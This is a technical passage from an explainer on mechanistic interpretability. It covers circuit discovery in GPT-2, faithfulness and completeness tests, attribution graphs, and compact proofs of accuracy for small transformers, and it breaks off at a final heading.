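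Cammarata has since said that some people took his claims too far and that he is not offering a full solution. He separates the claim that neurons are a good place to start from a much more speculative one, that studying them might be most of what interpretability needs. The evidence so far supports the first claim fairly well. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had already found that neurons can describe how a model does a task as compactly as SAE features can. If the audit holds up, researchers could skip training SAEs and avoid the remainder they leave unexplained, at least within MLPs.

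### How the parts act together

Nanda also objects that the parts in any list, whether neurons, features or pieces of weights, could combine in ways that can't be predicted from their labels. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, but he thinks that each neuron researchers understand makes its neighbours easier to understand. He also suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than looking for "deception" directly, since the parts that contribute to deception may not resemble our idea of it.

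Knowing what each neuron measures may not tell us what the whole network computes, as the two-neuron network from the proof about ranges shows. One neuron measures how far x₁ exceeds x₂, and the other how far x₂ exceeds x₁. Adding them gives the distance between the two numbers, while subtracting the second from the first gives x₁ − x₂, which can be negative. The neurons and their labels are the same in both networks, but only the network that adds them never outputs a negative number.

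Here the difference is a single sign, which anyone can check. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons and nearly 5 quadrillion groups of three. Most of these combinations probably do nothing interesting, but the labels don't show which ones matter. Gaps in the list also compound. If a behaviour depends on 20 poles, and each independently has a 90% chance of having one main job, the chance that all 20 do is only about 12%.

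*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that support the same computation, without deciding in advance which behaviours to explain. It found thousands, for tasks including grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of prompts reserved for testing, a group of at most 128 neurons within one layer passed tests of whether it was necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. On the other 89.7%, the computation may involve more neurons, or the method may have missed the right group. Even where one group passes, another might also pass, a possibility that *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examines. If a model has two routes to the same answer, a researcher who finds only one won't know what the model will do when it takes the other.

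## Explaining one behaviour and checking the explanation

Researchers can explain a single behaviour without labelling every part of a network, because many parts have little effect on it. For example, a shop that only needs to understand how its model handles refunds can ignore how it writes poems. But someone still has to check that the explanation hasn't left out a part that matters, such as a second mechanism that produces the same answer.

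### Finding a circuit in GPT-2

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it prefers "Mary" to "John". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this preference to a circuit of 26 heads. In outline, they did the following:

1. Choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure. The researchers filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. For each prompt they took the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The average was 3.56, which corresponds to giving the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.
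2. Write a second version of each prompt with three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but patch in one head's activation from the second version. Keep the head if the difference between the two scores changes a lot.
4. Start with the heads that affect the output directly, then look for the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input.
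5. State the algorithm that the heads carry out, and use it to predict the results of new interventions.

Ordinary patching can't show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head. Wang and colleagues therefore used *path patching*, which changes only what a head sends to a chosen destination.

The proposed algorithm has three steps. *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has appeared before. *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") use this information to reduce the attention that later heads give to "John". *Name mover heads* then copy the remaining name, "Mary", into the prediction. Some induction heads help detect the repetition, and two other heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

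The algorithm does not specify whether the early heads pass on the name "John" or only the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in activations from prompts that repeated a different name in the same position, and the result barely changed. When they changed the position instead, the score difference fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. So the early heads mostly pass on the position. A researcher who relied on earlier work describing induction heads as copying tokens would have misunderstood what they do here.

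The choice of measure also limits what the circuit explains. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of these prompts, but the right name's average probability is only 49%, because the model also gives probability to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, probably because it counted an answer as correct only when the right name was the most likely of all tokens. The circuit explains why the model ranks Mary above John, but not why it predicts a name at all.

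### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average score difference when the circuit works normally and every head outside it is set to its average activation from the three-name prompts. K is a set of heads to remove from the circuit, and C∖K is the circuit without them.

- *Faithfulness*: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit does the task about as well as the model.
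- *Completeness*: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
- *Minimality*: for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K of other heads in it for which |F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)| is large, so every head does something.

The GPT-2 circuit has F(C) = 3.10 against 3.56 for the model, so it reproduces 87% of the behaviour. But even a perfectly faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and scores 4 if either one works. A circuit containing only the first route also scores 4, so it is perfectly faithful. The completeness test removes a set of components K from both the circuit and the model. If K is the first route, the circuit drops to 0 while the model still scores 4 by using the second, which reveals the omission. Patching each route separately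 would have shown no effect.

GPT-2 small has spare routes. When the researchers removed all the name mover heads, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these *backup name mover heads* to the circuit. They suspect that the backups exist because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so trains it to work without them.

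Even with the backups, the circuit failed the completeness test. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers tried random subsets and whole groups of heads, and found no large discrepancy. Then they searched for bad cases and found a subset for which the circuit and the model differed by 3.09, or 87% of the model's full score difference. They could not say what most of the heads in such subsets had in common. In the minimality test, every head in the circuit changed the result by at least 1% of the full score difference under some condition.

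A simpler circuit, without the backups and the two opposing heads, differed from the model by only 0.1, while the full circuit differed by 0.46. The simpler circuit is therefore better by faithfulness alone, but randomly removing parts easily showed that it was less complete.

All these tests also leave the MLPs in place. The model can still do the task if the researchers remove any one MLP other than the first, but it fails if they remove all the later ones together. The 26 heads are therefore only part of the mechanism, and Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to later work.

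### Causal scrubbing

Patching usually looks for a change in the output, whereas *causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks whether the model's behaviour stays the same. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the tester replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. The experiment that changed the repeated name but kept its position was a small test of this kind.

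A fuller test of the GPT-2 explanation would replace many activations at once. Replacements for the duplicate token heads would come from prompts with other names in the same positions. Replacements for the name mover heads could come from any prompt whose right answer is "Mary", and those for heads outside the circuit could come from any prompt. If the explanation is right, the model should still prefer "Mary". If the preference disappears, the model needed some of the information that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

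An explanation can pass this test without being informative. If it treats no two prompts as equivalent, the tester can only replace each activation with itself, and nothing changes. So a pass is meaningful only if the explanation allows many replacements. The result also applies only to the prompts tested, and researchers usually report it as an average.

### How an average hides a rare failure

Suppose a team finds a circuit for working out refunds in the shop's customer-service model. On 1,000 questions, it checks whether the circuit gives the same amount as the whole model:

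| Kind of question | Number of questions | Circuit agrees with the model |
|---|---|---|
| One order, paid in pounds | 700 | 700 |
| Several orders, paid in pounds | 250 | 250 |
| Order paid in a foreign currency | 50 | 0 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 950 (95%) |

The circuit is 95% faithful but fails on every question about foreign currency, presumably because it lacks the part of the model that converts amounts. Someone who saw only the average might think the missing 5% was noise spread over all questions. If the test had contained no questions about foreign currency, the circuit would have scored 100%.

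Comparing averages can hide even more. If the circuit's score difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, F(C) equals F(M), even though the circuit is wrong on every prompt.

Barez and colleagues recommend also reporting *behavioural coverage*, the share of prompts on which patching the circuit changes the result by at least a chosen amount. They also recommend studying the prompts where the change is smaller. Breaking results down by kind of question, as in the table, helps too. But both methods work only if the test set includes the rare kind of question.

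### Attribution graphs

The GPT-2 method requires a researcher to choose a task and write matched prompts before starting. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that can start from any single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a more readable proxy model and trace the computation through that:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature in one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones. If f₁, f₂, … are the lists of feature strengths in each layer, the predicted MLP output in layer ℓ is B₁f₁ + B₂f₂ + … + B_ℓf_ℓ, with a separate set of matrices B for each ℓ.
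2. Use these predictions instead of the real MLP outputs. The result is the *replacement model*.
3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the features missed as *error nodes*, and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. On this prompt, the corrected replacement now gives exactly the original's output.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one, which is its strength multiplied by a weight. Draw the result as an *attribution graph*.
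5. Remove the weakest contributions, group similar features and label the groups.

Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards a "say Austin" feature, a "capital" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 1, and an error node contributes 0.5. The total input to "say Austin" is then (2 × 1.5) + (3 × 1) + 0.5 = 6.5. The features account for 6 of this, and the remaining 0.5 is unexplained. Removing weak contributions typically leaves about a tenth of the features and other nodes, but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

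Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". There was also a more direct route from Dallas to "Austin". To test this explanation, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for a possible final word, such as "rabbit", were often active before the second line began, and changing them at that point changed the ending.

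The swap from Texas to California is good evidence because it changed the answer in the way the graph predicted. Some other checks are weaker. The intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, and often changed whole groups of features at once.

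Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that their published examples are successes and even these show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They found planning features in only about half of the poems they studied. The model may not have planned the other poems, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

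The graphs also leave out why the model attends to particular earlier words. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the prediction "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not the induction step that made the model attend to it. In July 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) introduced a way to explain attention patterns through pairs of interacting features, and added this information to the graphs. An open-source program, *circuit-tracer*, now lets other researchers build and test attribution graphs on models that already have transcoders. The figure of a quarter predates both, so it doesn't measure how often the current method succeeds.

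Graphs also normally show only active features, but an inactive feature can matter. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, a researcher has to pick out the "can't answer" features from millions of other inactive ones and work out why they stayed off.

Labelling features is difficult even when researchers can check every input. Ameisen and colleagues recorded what each feature did on all 10,000 prompts that add two numbers from 0 to 99. They had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" based on examples in ordinary text, but the full table showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, so it would stay off for 7 + 8. They expect such mistakes to be worse for features about refusing requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

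### When the proxy works differently

The replacement model imitates the original much less closely without its corrections. For a small 18-layer model, the largest transcoder produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The prompts were fairly demanding, because the researchers kept only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident.

A better match wouldn't show how the original model computes its answers. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a transcoder could have no error on its training text and still have learned a different function, with the difference appearing only on unusual inputs. They also found a possible difference in mechanism. To complete "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a proxy with a separate transcoder for each layer used chains in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer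 version collapsed the repeated Copenhagen features into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but if the original model also builds up its answer gradually, the graph shows the wrong mechanism.

Researchers can test a proxy by making the same change in it and in the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer after the change, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, but the disagreement grew with each layer. The graphs did better at ranking influences between features. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.72 with the effects measured by removing features from the original model.

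The proxy does especially badly on unusual inputs, which is a problem for anyone looking for hidden behaviour. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a disguised request for malicious software, in which the letters of some words were scrambled. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proposes an algorithm for checking whether two networks work alike without first explaining either, and demonstrates it on toy models and pretrained language models. If such a method proved reliable, researchers could use it to reject proxies that give the right outputs by the wrong means.

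### Several explanations for the same evidence

The algorithm for GPT-2 small removes the repeated name and chooses the other one. A different algorithm would find the subject of the last clause and choose the other name. In the standard prompts the repeated name is always that subject, so the two algorithms give the same answer. They can also imply the same patching results, for instance that changing which name is excluded will change the answer.

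Separating them requires prompts on which they give different answers. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice. Mary is still the grammatically correct answer, but looking for a repeated name no longer identifies her. The model ranked the wrong name higher in 23% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% normally and 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. An algorithm based only on grammar wouldn't make these extra errors. But the model still ranked the right name higher in 77% of the prompts, which an algorithm that only removes repeated names can't explain. Wang and colleagues used their circuit to predict a weakness that the standard prompts had not shown, although they admit that someone could have found it without the circuit.

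Redundancy also makes the evidence ambiguous, because if a model stores the same value in two places, patching may support an explanation that locates it in either. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery, since different methods of analysis can give different circuits for one behaviour. The size of the parts also affects the result. A researcher who treats each attention head as doing one job can't discover that it does two. Researchers have had to revise their published explanations even for small networks trained on a single kind of mathematical operation.

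### How hard it is to find the right circuit

There are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, so nobody can test every possible circuit. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether there are reliably fast methods that avoid such a search. They considered networks made only of MLPs and several questions that a researcher might ask about them:

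| Query | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit | Which neurons can produce the behaviour on their own? |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Which neurons can do so, and which one of them is indispensable to that circuit? |
| Necessary circuit | Which neurons belong to every circuit that can produce the behaviour? |
| Ablation or clamping | Removing or fixing which neurons stops the whole network from producing it? |
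| Robustness | How many neurons can one remove, whichever they are, without stopping it? |
| Patched circuit | Patching which neurons changes the output for given inputs? |
| Gnostic neurons | Which neurons respond mainly to a particular concept? |

A necessary circuit would be especially useful for verification. For example, if every circuit that could reveal a password used the same neuron, removing that neuron would disable all of them.

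Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of these queries are at least as hard as verifying ReLU networks in general, which is NP-complete. Using networks with few layers doesn't remove the difficulty, and for many queries neither does accepting an approximate answer. It also matters whether the circuit has to work on particular inputs or on all of them:

- For one input x: is there a small circuit C with C(x) = M(x)?
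- For the whole input space: is there a small circuit C with C(x) = M(x) for every x?

One can check a proposed answer to the first question by running the circuit and the model once. Checking an answer to the second requires a proof about every input, which is hard even when the circuit is already given. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to help explain why circuits that look faithful on test inputs can fail on others.

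Some less ambitious queries are easy, including versions of the quasi-minimal one. Suppose a researcher lists 1,024 neurons in some order and removes them from the top of the list. The behaviour works with none removed and fails with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron must break it. The researcher can test the halfway point, narrow the search to the half of the list in which the result changes, and repeat. Ten tests are enough to find a circuit that works and a neuron it can't do without, but the circuit may contain hundreds of useless neurons.

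These results are about the hardest networks, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues still think the worst case is a sensible starting point because so little is known about trained networks. They also note that existing methods often disagree or find unfaithful circuits. Researchers usually patch parts one at a time and keep those with large effects, which is fast but can miss backup parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits with provable guarantees. It distinguishes between circuits that cannot lose any single part and the smallest possible circuit, which is harder to find.

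### Whether an explanation only has to predict

One response to these problems is to require only that an explanation predict what the model will do and how interventions will change that. On this view, two explanations that predict equally well are equally good. Barez and colleagues include a measure of this kind in their evaluation framework. It is the probability that people predict the model's behaviour correctly with the explanation, minus the probability that they do so without it. If people are right 85% of the time with the explanation and 70% without, its utility is 15 percentage points.

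This is enough for many purposes. A developer who wants to correct a wrong answer needs an intervention that works, and doesn't need to know whether another explanation would have suggested the same one. People who think understanding requires a single correct explanation can add stricter criteria, or accept an explanation only if several different kinds of test support it.

For verification, the useful predictions are about inputs nobody has run, since anyone can check a given prompt by running the model on it. An explanation that correctly predicted 30,000 randomly drawn answers would probably also predict the answers to similar questions. But if the shop wants to know how often its model gets refunds wrong, it could learn just as much by grading those 30,000 answers. The explanation is more valuable if it shows where to look for failures, as the GPT-2 circuit did, or supports conclusions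 about inputs unlike those in the sample.

Rival explanations are most likely to differ on inputs unlike the sample. Two accounts of the refund mechanism might give the same predictions for every question from the last three months but different ones for a prompt containing a secret trigger. Choosing the simpler account wouldn't rule out the trigger, but proving that the output stays within certain limits for every question would. The proof would be just as valid if the explanation that led to it were only one of several.

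## Turning an explanation into a proof

The proof that a sorting program works for every list was short because it relied on how the program sorts. An explanation of a trained network might shorten a proof in the same way, by showing which inputs the network treats alike, so that one calculation can cover all of them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on networks small enough that they could also run every input and compare the results.

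### How a computation can be a proof

A *compact proof* combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program reads a network's weights and outputs a number. The argument, which a person writes once, shows that for any network this number is at most the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a network therefore proves a lower bound on its accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of steps the program takes, because the argument is short by comparison.

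The explanation guides the design of the program, but the proof doesn't assume that the explanation is true. Wherever the program skips part of the network, it uses the worst case for that part. If the explanation is wrong and the skipped part matters, the program outputs a low number, which can make the proof useless but not false. Ordinary ablation is less strict because it replaces the real values with zero or an average, which may be harmless when the real values are not.

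Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy but takes the longest. A program that always outputs 0% as a lower limit on accuracy takes almost no time and is correct for every network, but is uninformative. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a lower limit close to the true accuracy with a small fraction of the computation needed to run every input.

### A network that finds the largest number

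Gross and colleagues trained transformers to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K. In the main experiment, K is 4 and each number is between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each transformer has one layer with one attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. Their average accuracy over all possible inputs was 99.92%.

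The networks learned a simple algorithm in which the head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the prediction. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4, so 50 gets roughly 480 times as much attention as 45. The hard cases have other numbers close to the largest. If the input is 49, 49, 49, 50, the 50 gets only about 53% of the attention.

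This account omits some parts of the network. The last number has a direct path to the output that bypasses the head, and the network records each number's position, although the order shouldn't matter. Both effects are small. Removing the effect of position on attention barely changed average accuracy. The head also copies numbers below about 7 unreliably, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

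### From four numbers to three

The researchers' first shortcut relies on how an attention head combines its inputs. Take an input, one wrong answer, and the *lead*, meaning the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. Let wᵢ be the attention weight of the i-th number before the head rescales the weights to add up to 1, let vᵢ be how much copying that number changes the lead, and let u be the contribution of the direct path. Leaving out position,

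lead = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄) + u.

All the weights are positive, so the lead is positive exactly when the following sum is positive:

S = w₁(v₁ + u) + w₂(v₂ + u) + w₃(v₃ + u) + w₄(v₄ + u).

This sum has a separate term for each number. As long as the last number and the largest number stay the same, the sum for a mixed input is therefore an average of the sums for simpler ones. For example,

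S(50, 20, 30, 10) = ½ S(50, 20, 20, 10) + ½ S(50, 30, 30, 10).

If the network is right on both of the simpler inputs, both sums on the right are positive, so it is also right on the mixed one. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or about 262,000, such combinations. The program deals with position by assuming the least favourable order.

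Gross and colleagues call this the *cubic* proof, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. It proves an average accuracy of 95.3% with about four million times fewer arithmetic operations than running the network on every input. The missing 4.6 percentage points are mostly due to conservative counting. If the network fails on one of the simpler inputs, or might fail in the worst order, the program has to count every input that depends on it as a failure, even if the network gets many of them right.

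### Shorter proofs and weaker limits

The researchers shortened the proof further by not checking every combination of three numbers. Small numbers get little attention, so the program can treat all numbers far enough below the largest as one group and assume the worst about them. It has to count an input as a failure if another number is too close to the largest. If "too close" means exactly one below, this rule alone counts about 6% of all inputs as failures.

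Assuming the worst about each part of a network separately can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose two parts depend on the same number. For one value of that number they contribute 6 and −5 to the lead, and for another value −5 and 6. The total is 1 either way. But a program that takes the worst case of each part separately adds −5 and −5 and gets −10, although no input produces this. The same problem arose in the two-neuron network when a verifier treated its neurons as unrelated.

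The remedy is to move whatever varies with the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst cases. If f depends on x and y, and g depends on y and z, the program uses

min(f + g) ≥ min(f + ḡ) + min(g − ḡ),

where ḡ is the average of g over z and so depends only on y. In the example this gives the correct answer, 1. In the experiments, it doubled the proven accuracy of the shorter proof from 34.9% to 70.2%.

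These are some of the main strategies. The compute figures are estimates rounded to powers of two, and the accuracies are averages over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
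| Also replace the attention scores with a simple pattern | 2²² (4 million) | 67.5% |
| Also simplify the direct path | 2²¹ (2 million) | 61.0% |
| Group the smaller numbers, and bound the attention error without multiplying out the matrices | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% |
| Do the same for the direct path | 2²¹ (2 million) | 28.3% |

The last four strategies save almost no computation on a network this small. All of them still require multiplying out the matrices that do the copying, a step the researchers could not shorten. Simplifying the attention and the direct path would save more in a larger network.

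Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Proofs that used more of the explanation were shorter but usually gave looser limits. But among proofs of the same kind, limits were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better. The researchers also counted how many numbers each proof left to brute-force calculation. Running every input leaves 2³⁰, one score for each of the 64 answers on each input, while the cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴.

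A proof's advantage over enumeration grows quickly with the size of the input. A transformer trained to find the largest of 20 numbers has 64²⁰, or about 10³⁶, possible inputs, and running them all would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and proved an average accuracy of 88.4% over all of them.

But 88.4% or even 95.3% is a low guaranteed accuracy. A tester who ran 64 random inputs without a failure could already claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 4.7%. Claim A, about wrong refunds, would require an accuracy of 99.99%. The proof's advantage over the test is that it establishes which groups of inputs the network gets right, so an attacker can't make the network fail with an input from those groups. Claim B, about the secret string, would require a proof that covers every group.

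### Structureless noise

Much of the loss comes from small errors that nobody can explain. The network computes how much attention each number gets by multiplying four matrices. A single pattern, in which larger numbers score higher, accounts for nearly all of the resulting table of attention scores and is about 620 times as strong as the next largest component.

A program can save time by replacing each of the four matrices with a simple version instead of multiplying them in full. Each simple version leaves out a small remainder that looks random. Gross and colleagues found that assuming the worst about how these remainders combine gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. More careful bounds on the remainders recovered part of the result.

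To illustrate the gap with invented numbers, suppose every entry in the four remainders is either 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry of their product is then the sum of 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms, each either 0.0001 or −0.0001. If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel and the total is typically about 0.018. If all the signs agree, the total is about 3.3, roughly 180 times as much. A proof has to allow for 3.3 unless it can show that the signs don't all agree.

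Gross and colleagues call this problem *compounding structureless errors*, or structureless noise. Multiplying out the matrices would give the real total, but the proof was supposed to avoid that work. Otherwise, the proof needs a reason why the signs don't agree, and for remainders that look random, there may be none except that agreement would be a surprising coincidence. In a network with many layers, each layer adds another remainder to an error that is already too large.

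### Modular addition

The Max-of-K networks had no MLP neurons. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the MLP of a transformer that adds numbers as if on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, and the trained network adds them all correctly. Earlier studies had worked out the MLP's inputs and outputs, but had confirmed them by running every pair, which doesn't explain how the MLP computes the outputs from the inputs.

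The network places each number on a circle and averages the positions of the two inputs, a and b. The average points in a direction halfway between them, at an angle of k(a + b)/2, where k depends on how many times the numbers go around the circle. To get the sum, the MLP has to double this angle. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has a preferred angle φ, and that its effect on the outputs follows twice that angle. Adding up the neurons then approximates an integral whose exact value is known:

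∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where φ runs once around the circle and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each neuron acts like one of the thin rectangles that students use to estimate the area under a curve.

Using this explanation, Yip and colleagues bounded the MLP's error without running it on any pair of numbers. Once they set aside a part that is easy to handle exactly, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, which limits how far the curve can stray from the top of each rectangle. The bound holds for all a, b and c, and the time to compute it grows only in proportion to the size of the MLP. In the network they studied most closely, the bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, depending on k, while the real error was 3% to 5%. The bound is so loose because a rectangle that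 is too tall partly cancels a neighbour that is too short, and the researchers had no quick way to account for this.

The analysis was repeated on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency k at its input and its output. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies in total, and for 82% of those the measured errors were below 10%. The typical error bound in those cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a calculation that ignored the explanation. These errors and bounds concern only how well the MLP approximates the integral, and don't prove that the whole network adds correctly.

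The study also shows why it is risky to dismiss small effects as noise. The networks' scores do not weaken when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, although the earlier account of these networks implied that they should. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, much weaker signal in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer in just those cases.

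### When two published explanations were incomplete

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to judge between rival explanations. In its main task, a network with one layer of neurons receives two reorderings of five objects and has to output the single reordering that has the same effect as carrying out both. Five objects can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

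Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that such networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead sort reorderings into classes, such as all those that move the second object to the fourth place. Wu and colleagues found that both accounts correctly describe individual neurons, but that neither fully explains how the neurons work together. The first account does not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication, and the second fits many different sets of weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

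In the new explanation, the weights of each neuron come from a small set of directions, and every reordering merely swaps these directions around. For the most common type of neuron there are five directions, evenly spaced in four dimensions. A network built exactly this way would treat all 14,400 inputs alike, apart from the labels. The proof uses this symmetry:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
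2. Run it on one input and note how far the right answer leads the best wrong one. By symmetry, the lead is the same for every input.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones in favour of a wrong answer.
4. Count the input as correct if the lead is larger than this limit.

If the lead is 5 and the limit is 3, the real network must be right. If the limit is 6, the network may still be right, but we can't count it as correct in the proof.

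Wu and colleagues tried this on 100 trained networks, all about 100% accurate. The proof gave a lower limit on accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and 0% for roughly half. It took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every input. This saving is small but should grow with the number of reorderings. A proof based on the account of Stander and colleagues gave a lower limit of 0% for every network.

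A limit of 0% for an accurate network means that the proof failed, so Wu and colleagues looked for the reason. They found that in 45% of the networks, the neurons did not match the explanation, for example because some of the required pairs of directions were missing. The average limit for the other networks was 91.7%. The researchers had not known that their explanation was wrong for so many networks until the proofs failed.

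Patching had not revealed these problems. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network for which that account could not be true. A tight limit is much stronger evidence than these interventions that an explanation is right. Because whoever translates an informal explanation into a program may make unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions, a loose limit is weaker evidence that the explanation is wrong.

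### Circuits with guarantees

A proof can also be about the explanation itself. The tests of the GPT-2 circuit compared it with the whole model on a sample of prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* instead uses α,β-CROWN, a competition-winning automated verifier, to prove that a circuit agrees with its network on every input in a region.

The method connects the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input and treats them as one larger network. The verifier computes how far apart their outputs can be when the input varies by up to a fixed amount around chosen images. To find a circuit, a program starts with the whole network and removes parts one at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove that the outputs stay close.

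A circuit may look faithful when the parts outside it are patched with zeros but not when they are patched with other values. In a variation of this method, the verifier can prove that the circuit stays close to the network for every combination of values those parts could have on any input in a region.

The researchers tested both guarantees on small image classifiers. For comparison, they also found circuits by checking only sampled inputs, and then measured how many of those circuits really stayed close to the network throughout the region:

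| Images | Sampled circuits that stay close | Average size, sampled and proven | Average time, sampled and proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 and 19.2 filters | 0.2 seconds and 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 and 15.8 neurons | 0.3 seconds and 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 and 29.6 filters | 0.1 seconds and 17 minutes |
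| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 and 6.8 filters | 0.01 seconds and 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits stay close, because the method only accepts circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so most of the sampled circuits were missing just a few parts. Circuits chosen by patching with zeros or averages did better on the patching test, but only 33% to 63% passed.

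Testing a circuit's parts one at a time can miss unnecessary ones. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a toy circuit whose parts each output 0 or 1, and whose result is 1 if an odd number of them output 1. Suppose one part outputs x₂ and two others both output x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the result is x₂. Removing either copy alone breaks the circuit, which makes both look essential, but removing them together changes nothing. Ruling this out normally requires testing every combination of parts. The paper proves that under certain conditions, which include guaranteeing both kinds of agreement at once, adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Removing parts one at a time is then enough to reach a circuit from which no combination of parts can be removed without making it unfaithful.

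Even this circuit may not be the smallest, since a quite different and smaller set of parts might do the same job. The guarantees also cover only small regions around the chosen images, and they establish only that the circuit agrees with the network, which may itself be wrong.

### Whether the approach can scale

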